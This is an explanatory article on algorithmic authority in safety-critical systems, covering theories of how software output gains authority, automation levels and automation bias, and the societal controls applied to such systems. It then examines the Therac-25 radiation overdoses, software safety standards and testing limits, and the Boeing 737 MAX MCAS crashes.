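# Algorithmic authority in safety-critical systems and how society manages its risks

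## What algorithmic authority means in a safety-critical system

Software output has algorithmic authority when people, rules or machines act on it without a person vouching for it each time. The Tow Center's *Algorithmic Power* defines an algorithm as a series of steps for solving a problem. Long division on paper is one example. An algorithm's output has authority when, for instance, a driver turns left because a phone shows a left turn, or a clerk refuses a payment because a computed score is below a set threshold.

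A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or deny them care they need to stay safe. Flight controls, radiation machines and driverless cars qualify. So does the formula that ranks patients waiting for a transplant, although it does not physically act on anyone. Societies already manage dangerous technology through methods such as engineering standards, government approval, inspections and lawsuits. Most of these are older than software, and how well they work on it has to be judged case by case.

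### Where the idea comes from

Clay Shirky, an American writer on the internet, described algorithmic authority in a 2009 essay that the P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* reproduces at length. His examples were Google's search results and Wikipedia. Shirky defines algorithmic authority as people's decision to treat as authoritative "an unmanaged process of extracting value from diverse, untrustworthy sources", with no human beside the result to say "Trust this because you trust me". An encyclopedia's editors clean their material before they print it, whereas PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them, takes in poor material along with good, and nobody checks the list before the user sees it.

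Shirky described three steps by which a tool becomes an authority. First, a process combines material from many unvetted sources, and no manager signs off on the result. Next, it produces good results and people come to trust it, but it is still only a tool. It becomes an authority when members of a group notice that the others trust it too, and from then on the group accepts looking something up there as answering the question. Shirky concluded that authority is a social agreement and comes in degrees, from good enough to settle a bet in a bar to good enough for a dissertation defence. He thought most algorithmic sources of the time were closer to the first.

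An agreement of this kind also determines who is blamed. In *Legal and Algorithmic Authority*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale highlighted Shirky's remark that a person who is wrong on good authority is not at fault. He drew a parallel with courts, which distinguish precedents that bind a judge from those that only persuade. Some software output is now binding, while a search result is only persuasive.

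Pasquale's fuller reply, *Assessing Algorithmic Authority*, is mostly about secrecy. People accept the outcome of a vote or an auction because they can know the rules. Google's ranking rules are trade secrets, and they probably change so fast that an inspector could learn little about their biases from a snapshot. Pasquale added that the success of such systems depends on their owners convincing the public that the results are important as well as accurate. Once a private company matters enough, its "secret laws" deserve scrutiny. This doesn't refute Shirky's account of how authority arises, but it does show that a group's agreement to trust a source is poor evidence that the source deserves it.

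The idea soon spread beyond search engines. *Algorithmic Authority* (Lustig, 2022), a study of Bitcoin users that first appeared in 2015, defined it as the legitimate power of algorithms to direct human action and to affect which information people consider true. One of Lustig's examples was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks where software determines which workers see which jobs. The Bitcoin users in the study preferred an algorithm to banks and governments, but they checked it against their own judgement and that of people they trusted. Lustig also observed that an algorithm needs to look objective and fully automatic to gain this legitimacy, even when people adjust it out of view.

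A year later, in *Algorithmic Authority*, Lustig, Pine and colleagues (2016) described the power of algorithms to manage human action and influence what information users can reach. They dropped the word "legitimate", which matters because people can be subject to an algorithm's authority without approving of it. An Uber driver whose passengers and fares depend on software is one example. People may not even know the algorithm is there. Lustig and colleagues cited research in which more than half the participants were unaware that an algorithm composed their Facebook feed. Shirky's last step, the shared awareness of trust, is therefore one of several routes to authority. Lustig and colleagues also warned that organisations can shift accountability from people to algorithms.

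### When the output can injure someone

Shirky's account, in which trust grows out of good results, suits systems whose mistakes do little harm. People who use a search engine often see it fail, so they can learn how far to rely on it. A machine that kills once in ten thousand uses looks flawless to almost everyone who works with it, so they can't learn its risks from experience.

A record without accidents is limited evidence of safety. If the chance of a fatal error is *p* on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* clean uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. A hospital that has treated 3,000 patients without a fatal error can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about one in a thousand. This also assumes that the software, patients and staff stay the same.

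Safety-critical systems also put different people at risk. Wikipedia's errors mostly harm people who agreed to rely on it, but a passenger hasn't agreed to rely on the flight software, and a patient may never learn that a formula set the order of the waiting list. Errors are also harder to repair. Wikipedia's editors can correct an article after publishing it, but nobody can take back a dose of radiation. A single error can also do more damage. A ranking built from millions of links can tolerate many bad ones, but a drug pump will deliver the wrong dose if someone enters the wrong body weight.

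Citing a trusted source to excuse a mistake is harmless in casual conversation, but on a hospital ward the same excuse gives staff an incentive to defer to the algorithm. A nurse who harms a patient by following the system's advice can cite that advice in defence, while one who harms a patient by overriding it can cite only personal judgement.

### Advisory, decision and control authority

Software has advisory authority when people are free to reject its output but usually follow it, as they do with directions on a phone. This freedom is easy to overrate because, as the Tow Center observed, even when a human operator makes the final decision, the algorithm has already directed that person's attention to certain information or a recommended choice.

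An algorithm has decision authority when a law or an organisation's rule makes its output the final decision. At tennis tournaments that have replaced line judges with cameras, the umpire cannot overrule the computed call, even if they saw the ball land elsewhere.

Control authority means the software acts directly on the physical world. For example, a car's automatic emergency brake slows the car before the driver's foot has moved.

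Engineers approached the same subject by asking how a person and a computer should share a task. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their work gave the field a ten-level scale of automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) printed a version of the scale in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard. The scale is shown below alongside the kinds of authority.

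| Level | What the system does | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Displays all the options | Advisory, but slight |
| 3 | Displays a short list | Advisory |
| 4 | Displays one recommended option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out the option once a person approves | Advisory, with the action one keystroke away |
| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time | Control, subject to veto |
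| 7 | Acts, then reports | Control |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if a person asks | Control |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it | Control |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | Control |

The scale describes how a person and a machine divide the work, but it does not cover decision authority or any rule that binds the person. A program that displays one recommended option sits at level 4 whether the clerk may ignore the recommendation or is legally required to follow it. A low level therefore does not prove that a human is in charge.

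A single scale of automation also combines different kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and lets the designer choose a level of automation for each. A collision alarm can be highly automated in gathering and analysing information but leave the steering entirely to the pilot.

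In its 2003 standard, the FAA advised that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. (Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016) is the later edition.) The agency is now more permissive for aircraft, allowing automation to have high-risk control authority but with a far heavier burden of proof. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies individual tasks, because an aircraft as a whole is never simply "autonomous". Assistive automation helps a pilot who does the task. Supervised automation does the task while the pilot watches. Alternative automation needs no watching, but the pilot can still do the task by hand. Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task, so the FAA requires it to respond appropriately in every possible operating condition.

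### Law, design and habit

Some software has authority because a legislature or an agency gave it, so there is at least a document to read and an official to question. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a governing decision is legitimate only if an unbroken chain of authorisation connects it to the people it represents. Software can also gain authority less visibly, through its design. An engineer who connects software to the brakes gives it control over them, and one who leaves the "reject" button off a form turns the software's advice into a decision, perhaps without realising it.

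A system can gain authority through habit, without anyone granting it. In *Computer Says No*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Weggemans (2025) argues that authority depends on whether people recognise it, whatever the designers intended, and that tools meant to support decisions can end up being obeyed. Following the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Weggemans separates authority from both force and persuasion: people comply although nobody has compelled or convinced them. One Belgian driver who set out on an hour's trip to Brussels followed the navigation to Zagreb, even as the road signs changed from Dutch to French to German. A clearer example is a tourist who cycled into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam. He had seen the red signs and remembered thinking that he was not allowed in, but the navigation showed a bicycle lane. Trust alone does not explain why he went in, since he had doubts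 at the time.

Weggemans leaves out machines that act with nobody present, which a study of safety must include. But the thesis identifies a danger that formal approval can easily miss. When people follow a system's advice out of habit, the advice becomes something like a command. No one formally approves this change, so nothing prompts anyone to test the system for its new role.

Much of this compliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. In 2003 the FAA described it as using automation as a rule of thumb instead of actively looking for information, which can lead to errors of omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation failed to flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output without cross-checking it, or despite contrary evidence.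 Experimenters have measured both types of error. Training is at best a partial remedy. The FAA thought early training might reduce new users' errors of commission, but expected it to have less effect on errors of omission or on experts' errors.

People can also rely on a system too little. When the event an alarm is meant to catch is rare, most of the alarms will be false, even if the system is very sensitive. Users then start to ignore the system or switch it off, and it can lose its informal authority without any formal decision.

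### The case for relying on software

Speed is the most obvious of several good reasons to give software authority over dangerous tasks. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that an automatic ground-collision avoidance system saved an F-16 pilot who had lost consciousness. If a rule had limited automation to level 4, the system could only have recommended a climb, which the unconscious pilot could not have heard.

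Software can also be more accurate than the people it helps or replaces. In an FAA study of automation for electric vertical take-off aircraft, non-pilots using the second automation level tested flew more safely and precisely than the group of pilots. This is one result for one type of flying, but the FAA also credits decades of automation with reducing loss of control, mid-air collisions and crashes of airworthy aircraft into terrain.

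The remaining argument is consistency. A fixed formula gives the same output for identical patients at any hour. Engineers can also log its outputs, inspect its logic and test it on thousands of past cases, which they can't do with a doctor's intuition. The drawback is that a single flaw can affect every hospital or aircraft that runs the same version.

These benefits do not justify automating everything. The FAA lists over-reliance and fading manual skill among the drawbacks, and notes that automation can lighten routine work while making emergencies harder to manage. According to The Air Current, Europe's aviation regulator expects automation to increase steadily towards fully autonomous airliners some time after 2050, an assumption that is not part of the FAA's framework.

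### The social means of control

Society's tools for containing these risks act at different points in a system's life. The earliest is public participation, in which the people who will live with a system help shape its goals and rules, ideally before these are fixed. Engineering cannot replace it, because a safe system can still lack legitimacy. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of software that allocates resources without discrimination but pursues a goal the affected community had no say in.

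A standard is a published, agreed specification of how to build, test or manage a system, and it applies mainly during design. For instance, the standards body ASTM has a guide to analysing how aircraft functions are redistributed as systems become more autonomous, last updated in July 2026. Standards often require more effort where the danger is greater. *Enabling New Airspace Features for a More Complex and Growing NAS* (2025), from the American airline pilots' union ALPA, describes aviation's design assurance levels, which depend on how badly a system's failure would affect the aircraft's safety.

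Certification comes between design and service. A regulator or its delegate formally finds that the product meets set requirements. The evidence may be a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A permit covers the operation instead of the product. It allows a particular operator to run the system in a particular place, subject to conditions. The permit is issued before the first trip, and the issuing authority can tighten its conditions or withdraw it while the system is in use.

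The most immediate protection during use is override, a person's power to replace the software's output with a different decision. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, insists that crews be able to disengage automation instantly and keep ultimate authority over the aircraft. Override works only if the person notices that something is wrong, and automation bias makes that less likely.

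In an audit, someone other than the system's makers examines it against stated criteria. Auditors can do this before release but usually examine systems already in use, and they need to return when the software or the population changes. In incident reporting, which also takes place during use, operators or makers tell an authority about failures and near-failures, ideally while the failures are still small.

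Investigators establish the causes of accidents so that others can avoid them. This depends on publishing the findings, and IFALPA warns that late, incomplete or missing reports deprive the industry of safety lessons. Aviation has long had independent investigators, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a comparable board for algorithms.

Liability, the legal duty to answer for harm, also takes effect after an accident, though the prospect of paying can influence a company from the first design meeting. It requires someone identifiable to hold responsible. The FAA makes aircraft manufacturers responsible for ensuring that systems perform as intended and pilots responsible for conducting the flight safely. This division is hard to apply when a system has gained its authority through habit, because the maker can say it sold only advice and the user can say that everyone follows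 the system. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI's only legitimacy comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. If that is right, an institution that gives software authority should have to answer for the consequences.

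## The Therac-25 radiation machine and the rise of software safety standards

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation, and its software controlled a beam that could kill. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account, based on lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence. Leveson and Turner had little access to AECL's internal records, so they inferred some of what they wrote about its management.

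A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Most estimates of the overdoses fall between 8,000 and 25,000 rads. Three patients, one of whom already had terminal cancer, died of complications. Another patient lost a breast and the use of her arm.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a narrow beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target, which gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a light for aiming, and the beam was never supposed to come on there. If the full-strength beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it would hit the patient at nearly full intensity.

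An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that physically blocked unsafe settings. AECL left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing code from older models and leaving little documentation.

### The two faults

On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed electrons. It was a common slip, because most treatments used X-rays, and she was quick to fix it. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what the program did from AECL's own explanation, which leaves some questions open:

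1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program set a flag to record that data entry was complete.
2. A data-entry routine read the mode as X-ray and loaded the matching beam settings. It then began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The routine set the magnets in several stages, with a delay at each. It checked for corrections only during the first delay, because it then erased the marker that triggered the check.
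4. The operator changed the mode to electrons after that first delay. The screen showed the change, and a separate part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine finished and looked at the flag. The flag recorded only that the cursor had once reached the bottom of the screen, so the program went ahead with the old beam settings.

The turntable was now in position for electrons while the beam settings were for X-rays, and the program did not compare the two. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after his treatment, the same operator made the same correction for another man, again typing fast enough to trigger the fault, and the second man died within a month.

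The second fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the operator prepared the patient, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times. As Leveson and Turner explain, each pass added one to a stored number, and the program checked the turntable's position only if that number was not zero. The number occupied a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass.

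The operator happened to press "set" on one of those passes, while the turntable was still in the mirror position, and the beam came on at full energy. AECL corrected the error by setting the number to a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding one.

These faults explain three of the six accidents. Nobody has established which errors caused the other three, although the overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985 may have had the same cause as the one in Yakima.

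### Why people believed the machine

During the first Tyler overdose, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The reading was low because the intense beam had overwhelmed the machine's radiation detectors. A sheet attached to the machine explained the malfunction only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The machine classed the problem as a minor pause, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken.

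The operator had good reason to treat the error message as a nuisance. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and most malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety. According to Leveson and Turner, an operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had been told in training about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Operators could stop treatment, but a low dose reading gave them no reason to. The only real warning came from the patients' reactions. When the first victim, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", the technician replied that this was not possible.

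AECL's engineers told the Marietta physicist that the machine could not produce the error he suspected. After a patient in Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, the company sent the hospital two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it already knew about the Hamilton accident. The Yakima staff even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the burns.

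AECL's risk estimates made these denials more convincing. Its 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that traces how component failures could combine into an accident. The analysis gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either figure. It explicitly excluded remaining programming errors, so these figures appear to cover only hardware failures. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch design anyway and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The Yakima physicist later cited that claim as a reason the hospital had not suspected the machine.

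### Who found the faults

Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist at Tyler, took the machine out of service after the second overdose and worked with the operator to reproduce the error. They found that it depended on the speed of the correction. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The company then measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

Another physicist, Frank Borger, found the same bug in a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago. Fuses on that machine blew whenever a new class of students started using it, because beginners made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. The bug was harmless there because the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. This comes close to a controlled comparison, since the same error killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits.

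Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL for an independent check on the turntable in November 1985, four months before the first overdose in Tyler. It also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to force a full reset. AECL did not install the check. Instead of requiring a full reset, it cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the Therac-25 onto the market after its manufacturer, AECL, notified the agency that it was substantially equivalent to an existing product. At the time, only manufacturers and importers had to report accidents; Congress did not extend this duty to hospitals until 1990. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan of corrections, which AECL and the agency were still revising when the last overdose occurred. In February 1987, the FDA asked AECL to tell customers to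 stop routine use. The final plan, in July, included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse and an independent sensor on the turntable.

Leveson and Turner credit the machine's users with forcing AECL to act. Hospital physicists formed a user group, compared accidents that AECL had described as unique, and drew up their own list of changes, but they could do this only after patients had been hurt.

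### What the standards require

International standards for this kind of software followed over the next two decades. In 1998, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began publishing IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety systems across many industries. The developer first identifies the hazards and the functions needed to control them, such as cutting off a beam. Each function receives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much it must reduce the risk. For functions in continuous use, the maximum rate of dangerous failure ranges from 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 to 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4.

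The SIL then determines how the developer must work. How strongly the standard recommends each technique for specifying, designing and testing software depends on the level. Higher levels also call for assessors who are more independent, and at SIL 4 they must come from a separate organisation.

IEC 62304, a medical software standard published in 2006, has three safety classes: A, where no injury is possible; B, where a non-serious injury is possible; and C, where the software could contribute to death or serious injury. For class C, the manufacturer must document the requirements, architecture and detailed design, verify each unit, and control every later change. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume a 100% probability that the software will fail, whereas AECL's fault tree had in effect put that probability at zero. Protection outside the software, such as a hardware interlock,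 can justify a lower class, which gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep such protection.

Meeting either standard does not show that a finished product is safe. IEC 62304 does not cover validation of the complete medical device, and a manufacturer can complete every required document and still misunderstand the hazard. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a target, and following the recommended practices does not show that the software has met it.

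### The limit on testing

The obvious alternative is to run the software and count its failures. Suppose that failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). As with the 3/*n* rule for separate uses, setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*

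AECL's quality manager told users that the Therac-25 software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant hours of use. Even if those hours were free of failures and typical of hospital work, they could rule out only failure rates above about one per 900 hours. The table applies the formula to stricter targets.

| Target (dangerous failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one machine |
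|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ (some aircraft equipment) | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut the last figure to 340 years. A large fleet in service can accumulate hours faster, but any failures could then harm passengers.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli chose a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, one machine would run an average of 1.14 million years before failing. They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, successive fixes had reduced a program's failures from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend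 continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and finding the last bug alone would take more than 300,000 years.

Testing is more promising for software that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and engineers could test ten a second, testing would take about 16 months. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. Faster computers also help, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once simulated testing becomes extensive, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software's outputs are checked correctly.

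### Is a good process evidence of safety?

Because nobody can test directly for the lowest failure rates, standards mostly focus on how developers work. IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the recommendation is strongest for validating SIL 4 software. But the standard also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

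Littlewood and Strigini think it is reasonable to use stricter development practices for more critical software, but that following them is weak evidence that the software is reliable enough. They found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL) shows about the finished system. There was also little hard evidence that the practices work. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

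They reply that a good process supports a different claim, that the software may be perfect, meaning free of dangerous faults, because careful specification, review and proof aim to remove faults altogether. If the probability of perfection is *q*, the chance that the software ever fails dangerously is at most 1 − *q*, however long it runs. If *q* is 99%, the lifetime risk is at most 1%. By contrast, a small but constant failure rate makes a failure almost certain if the system runs for long enough.

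Process evidence is relevant for this reason, but someone still has to justify the 99%. That would require records of how often software built in a certain way later proved faulty, and Littlewood and Strigini found that those records were missing. Compliance with a standard should therefore raise confidence, but nobody can yet say precisely by how much, so it is a poor basis for claiming 10⁻⁹.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

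Code can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its requirements specify. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the case, Leveson (2017) argues that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, while most standards concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements. In her view, software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, and her main example is the harmless bug in the Therac-20. Safety depends on the machine, its operators, and the organisations that build and regulate it. She also warns that companies may stop working on safety once they comply with a standard, and that they often help write the standards.

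Leveson would keep probabilities of software failure out of safety decisions. She cites SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had been losing about one submarine every three years, but lost none in the programme in its first 54 years. SUBSAFE changed much else at the same time, however, so this record can't show that excluding probabilities made the difference. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with Leveson. They argue that choosing between two sets of safety practices requires asking which makes accidents less frequent, and that this is a question about probability. AECL's fault tree supports Leveson's distrust of invented numbers, but the 3/*T* calculation shows that people can also use probability to expose unsupported claims.

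Her alternative to estimating failure rates is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe its four steps, which are easy to apply to the Therac-25:

1. Define the losses to prevent, here a radiation overdose.
2. Map who or what controls the process and what feedback they receive. The software controls the beam and turntable, and relies on position switches and radiation detectors.
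3. Identify unsafe control actions, such as turning on the beam while the turntable is in the wrong position.
4. Work out how each could happen. For instance, overwhelmed detectors report a low dose, so the operator repeats the treatment.

No step requires a probability, and the analysis includes the operator's response, which AECL's fault tree could not capture as a component failure.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's approach to AI, arguing that developers can't make an AI system safe by improving the model alone, because harm also depends on how people and institutions use it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly through a system that classified them by risk. Dobbe argues that the system used illegitimate inputs and that its design took no account of what a false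 accusation would do to a family. A better design would have accounted for those consequences from the start and given families a proper way to contest the result.

Dobbe also doubts that adding a human supervisor is enough, since the supervisor may approve decisions without scrutiny and then take the blame. The Therac-25 operators were in much the same position. There is less evidence that AI companies can use the full method. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies and found that STPA could usefully structure their risk work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. They also cite a study with eight participants, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

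### Machine-learned parts

Conventional safety standards rely on tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no line of code that defines a pedestrian, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training. Engineers can find no fault in the training program, yet the network may still miss a person in an unusual pose. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about such systems, but it advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

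ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate set of methods is known. The report offers guidance but imposes no requirements, and the standards bodies have since begun work on a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on training data and on the evidence that a safety argument needs. European standards for the EU's AI Act are being developed separately.

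The 2024 report describes an arrangement that would be familiar to the Tyler physicists, in which a conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls. Engineers can then use an AI that is hard to verify, provided that the guard is simple and independent. This works well when they can define the dangerous state in advance and a sensor can detect it, as with a turntable in the wrong position. It is much harder to do when the danger is a missed diagnosis or a wrongly refused benefit, because no simple device can detect the error as it happens.

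## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification delegated to the manufacturer

An airliner may not carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, a far stricter requirement than the notification that let AECL sell the Therac-25. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, and its own employees had done some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

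### What MCAS did

The MAX is an updated version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they made the nose tend to rise. A rising nose increases the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the angle of attack, and if that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, MCAS reduced the nose's tendency to rise and made the control column feel heavier as the angle of attack increased. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

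MCAS had control authority and acted without a pilot's command or any notice to the pilots afterwards, which puts it near the top of the ten-level automation scale. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Pilots could interrupt it with thumb switches that adjusted the stabiliser electrically, or cut power to the stabiliser motor. On earlier 737s, they could also stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column, which was the most natural override. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing suspended this override whenever MCAS was active.

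The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight-control computers. On each flight, one computer ran MCAS, using only the sensor on its own side. A second reading was available, but the software did not compare the two readings.

If a pilot used the thumb switches, MCAS paused for five seconds, then acted again if the measured angle was still too high. With a working sensor, the angle fell as the nose came down and the cycle ended, but if the sensor was stuck at a high reading, the cycle could go on indefinitely.

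MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, with a limit of 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation. This version also required a high g-force before it would act, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone could not trigger it. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The low-speed version raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force requirement.

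MCAS had a limit on how far each activation could move the stabiliser, but no limit on the total movement from repeated activations. The cockpit scale shows the stabiliser's position in degrees, with zero as full nose-down. On the first aircraft that crashed, the stabiliser was at 6.1 when MCAS first activated. One activation of 0.6 degrees would have moved it to 5.5, while two uncorrected activations of 2.5 degrees would have moved it to 1.1, close to the end of its travel.

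### Lion Air flight 610

The fault began on 28 October 2018, when an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished one that read about 21 degrees too high. The engineer reported that the sensor had passed its installation test, but the photographs offered as evidence showed a different aircraft. Boeing and American investigators later found that the test could detect an error of that size.

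MCAS activated on the next flight, to Jakarta. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, noticed that the aircraft was diving. The captain eventually cut power to the stabiliser motor, more than two minutes after he had made an urgency call, and the crew adjusted it by hand for the rest of the trip. His entry in the maintenance log mentioned disagreements in airspeed and altitude but left out the stall warning and the cutout switches. KNKT considered the flight a serious incident that should have prompted an investigation. Instead, the aircraft took off again the next morning as flight 610. The flight recorder shows what followed:

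1. As the nose lifted, the false angle set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for most of the flight. The two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed.
2. About two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps. MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds.
3. The crew extended the flaps again, which prevented MCAS from operating, though they had no way of knowing this. When they retracted the flaps once more, it resumed.
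4. For over five minutes the captain countered each activation with the thumb switches. The first officer was busy finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed.
5. The captain handed over control without explaining how much he had been correcting the stabiliser. The first officer's corrections were too short, and in less than a minute the stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3. He pulled on the column with a force of up to 93 pounds, but the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

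It hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots also lacked an "AOA DISAGREE" warning, which was supposed to appear when the two angle readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had done. Boeing found the error in 2017 and scheduled a correction for 2020, because it considered the message supplementary and the crew did not need to act on it. KNKT, however, concluded that the missing warning left the pilots less able to understand what was happening.

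### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, which meant cutting power to the motor. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had that advice when their left sensor failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) describes how MCAS pushed the nose down twice before the crew cut power to the electric trim. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches, leaving the stabiliser tilted towards a dive. The crew could now move it only by turning a wheel by hand. But the engines were still at take-off power, and at high speed the force of the air makes the wheel very hard to turn. The first officer reported that it wasn't working. Electric trim inputs near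 the end of the recording indicate that the crew turned the electric trim back on. MCAS then acted again, and the aircraft dived into a field six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

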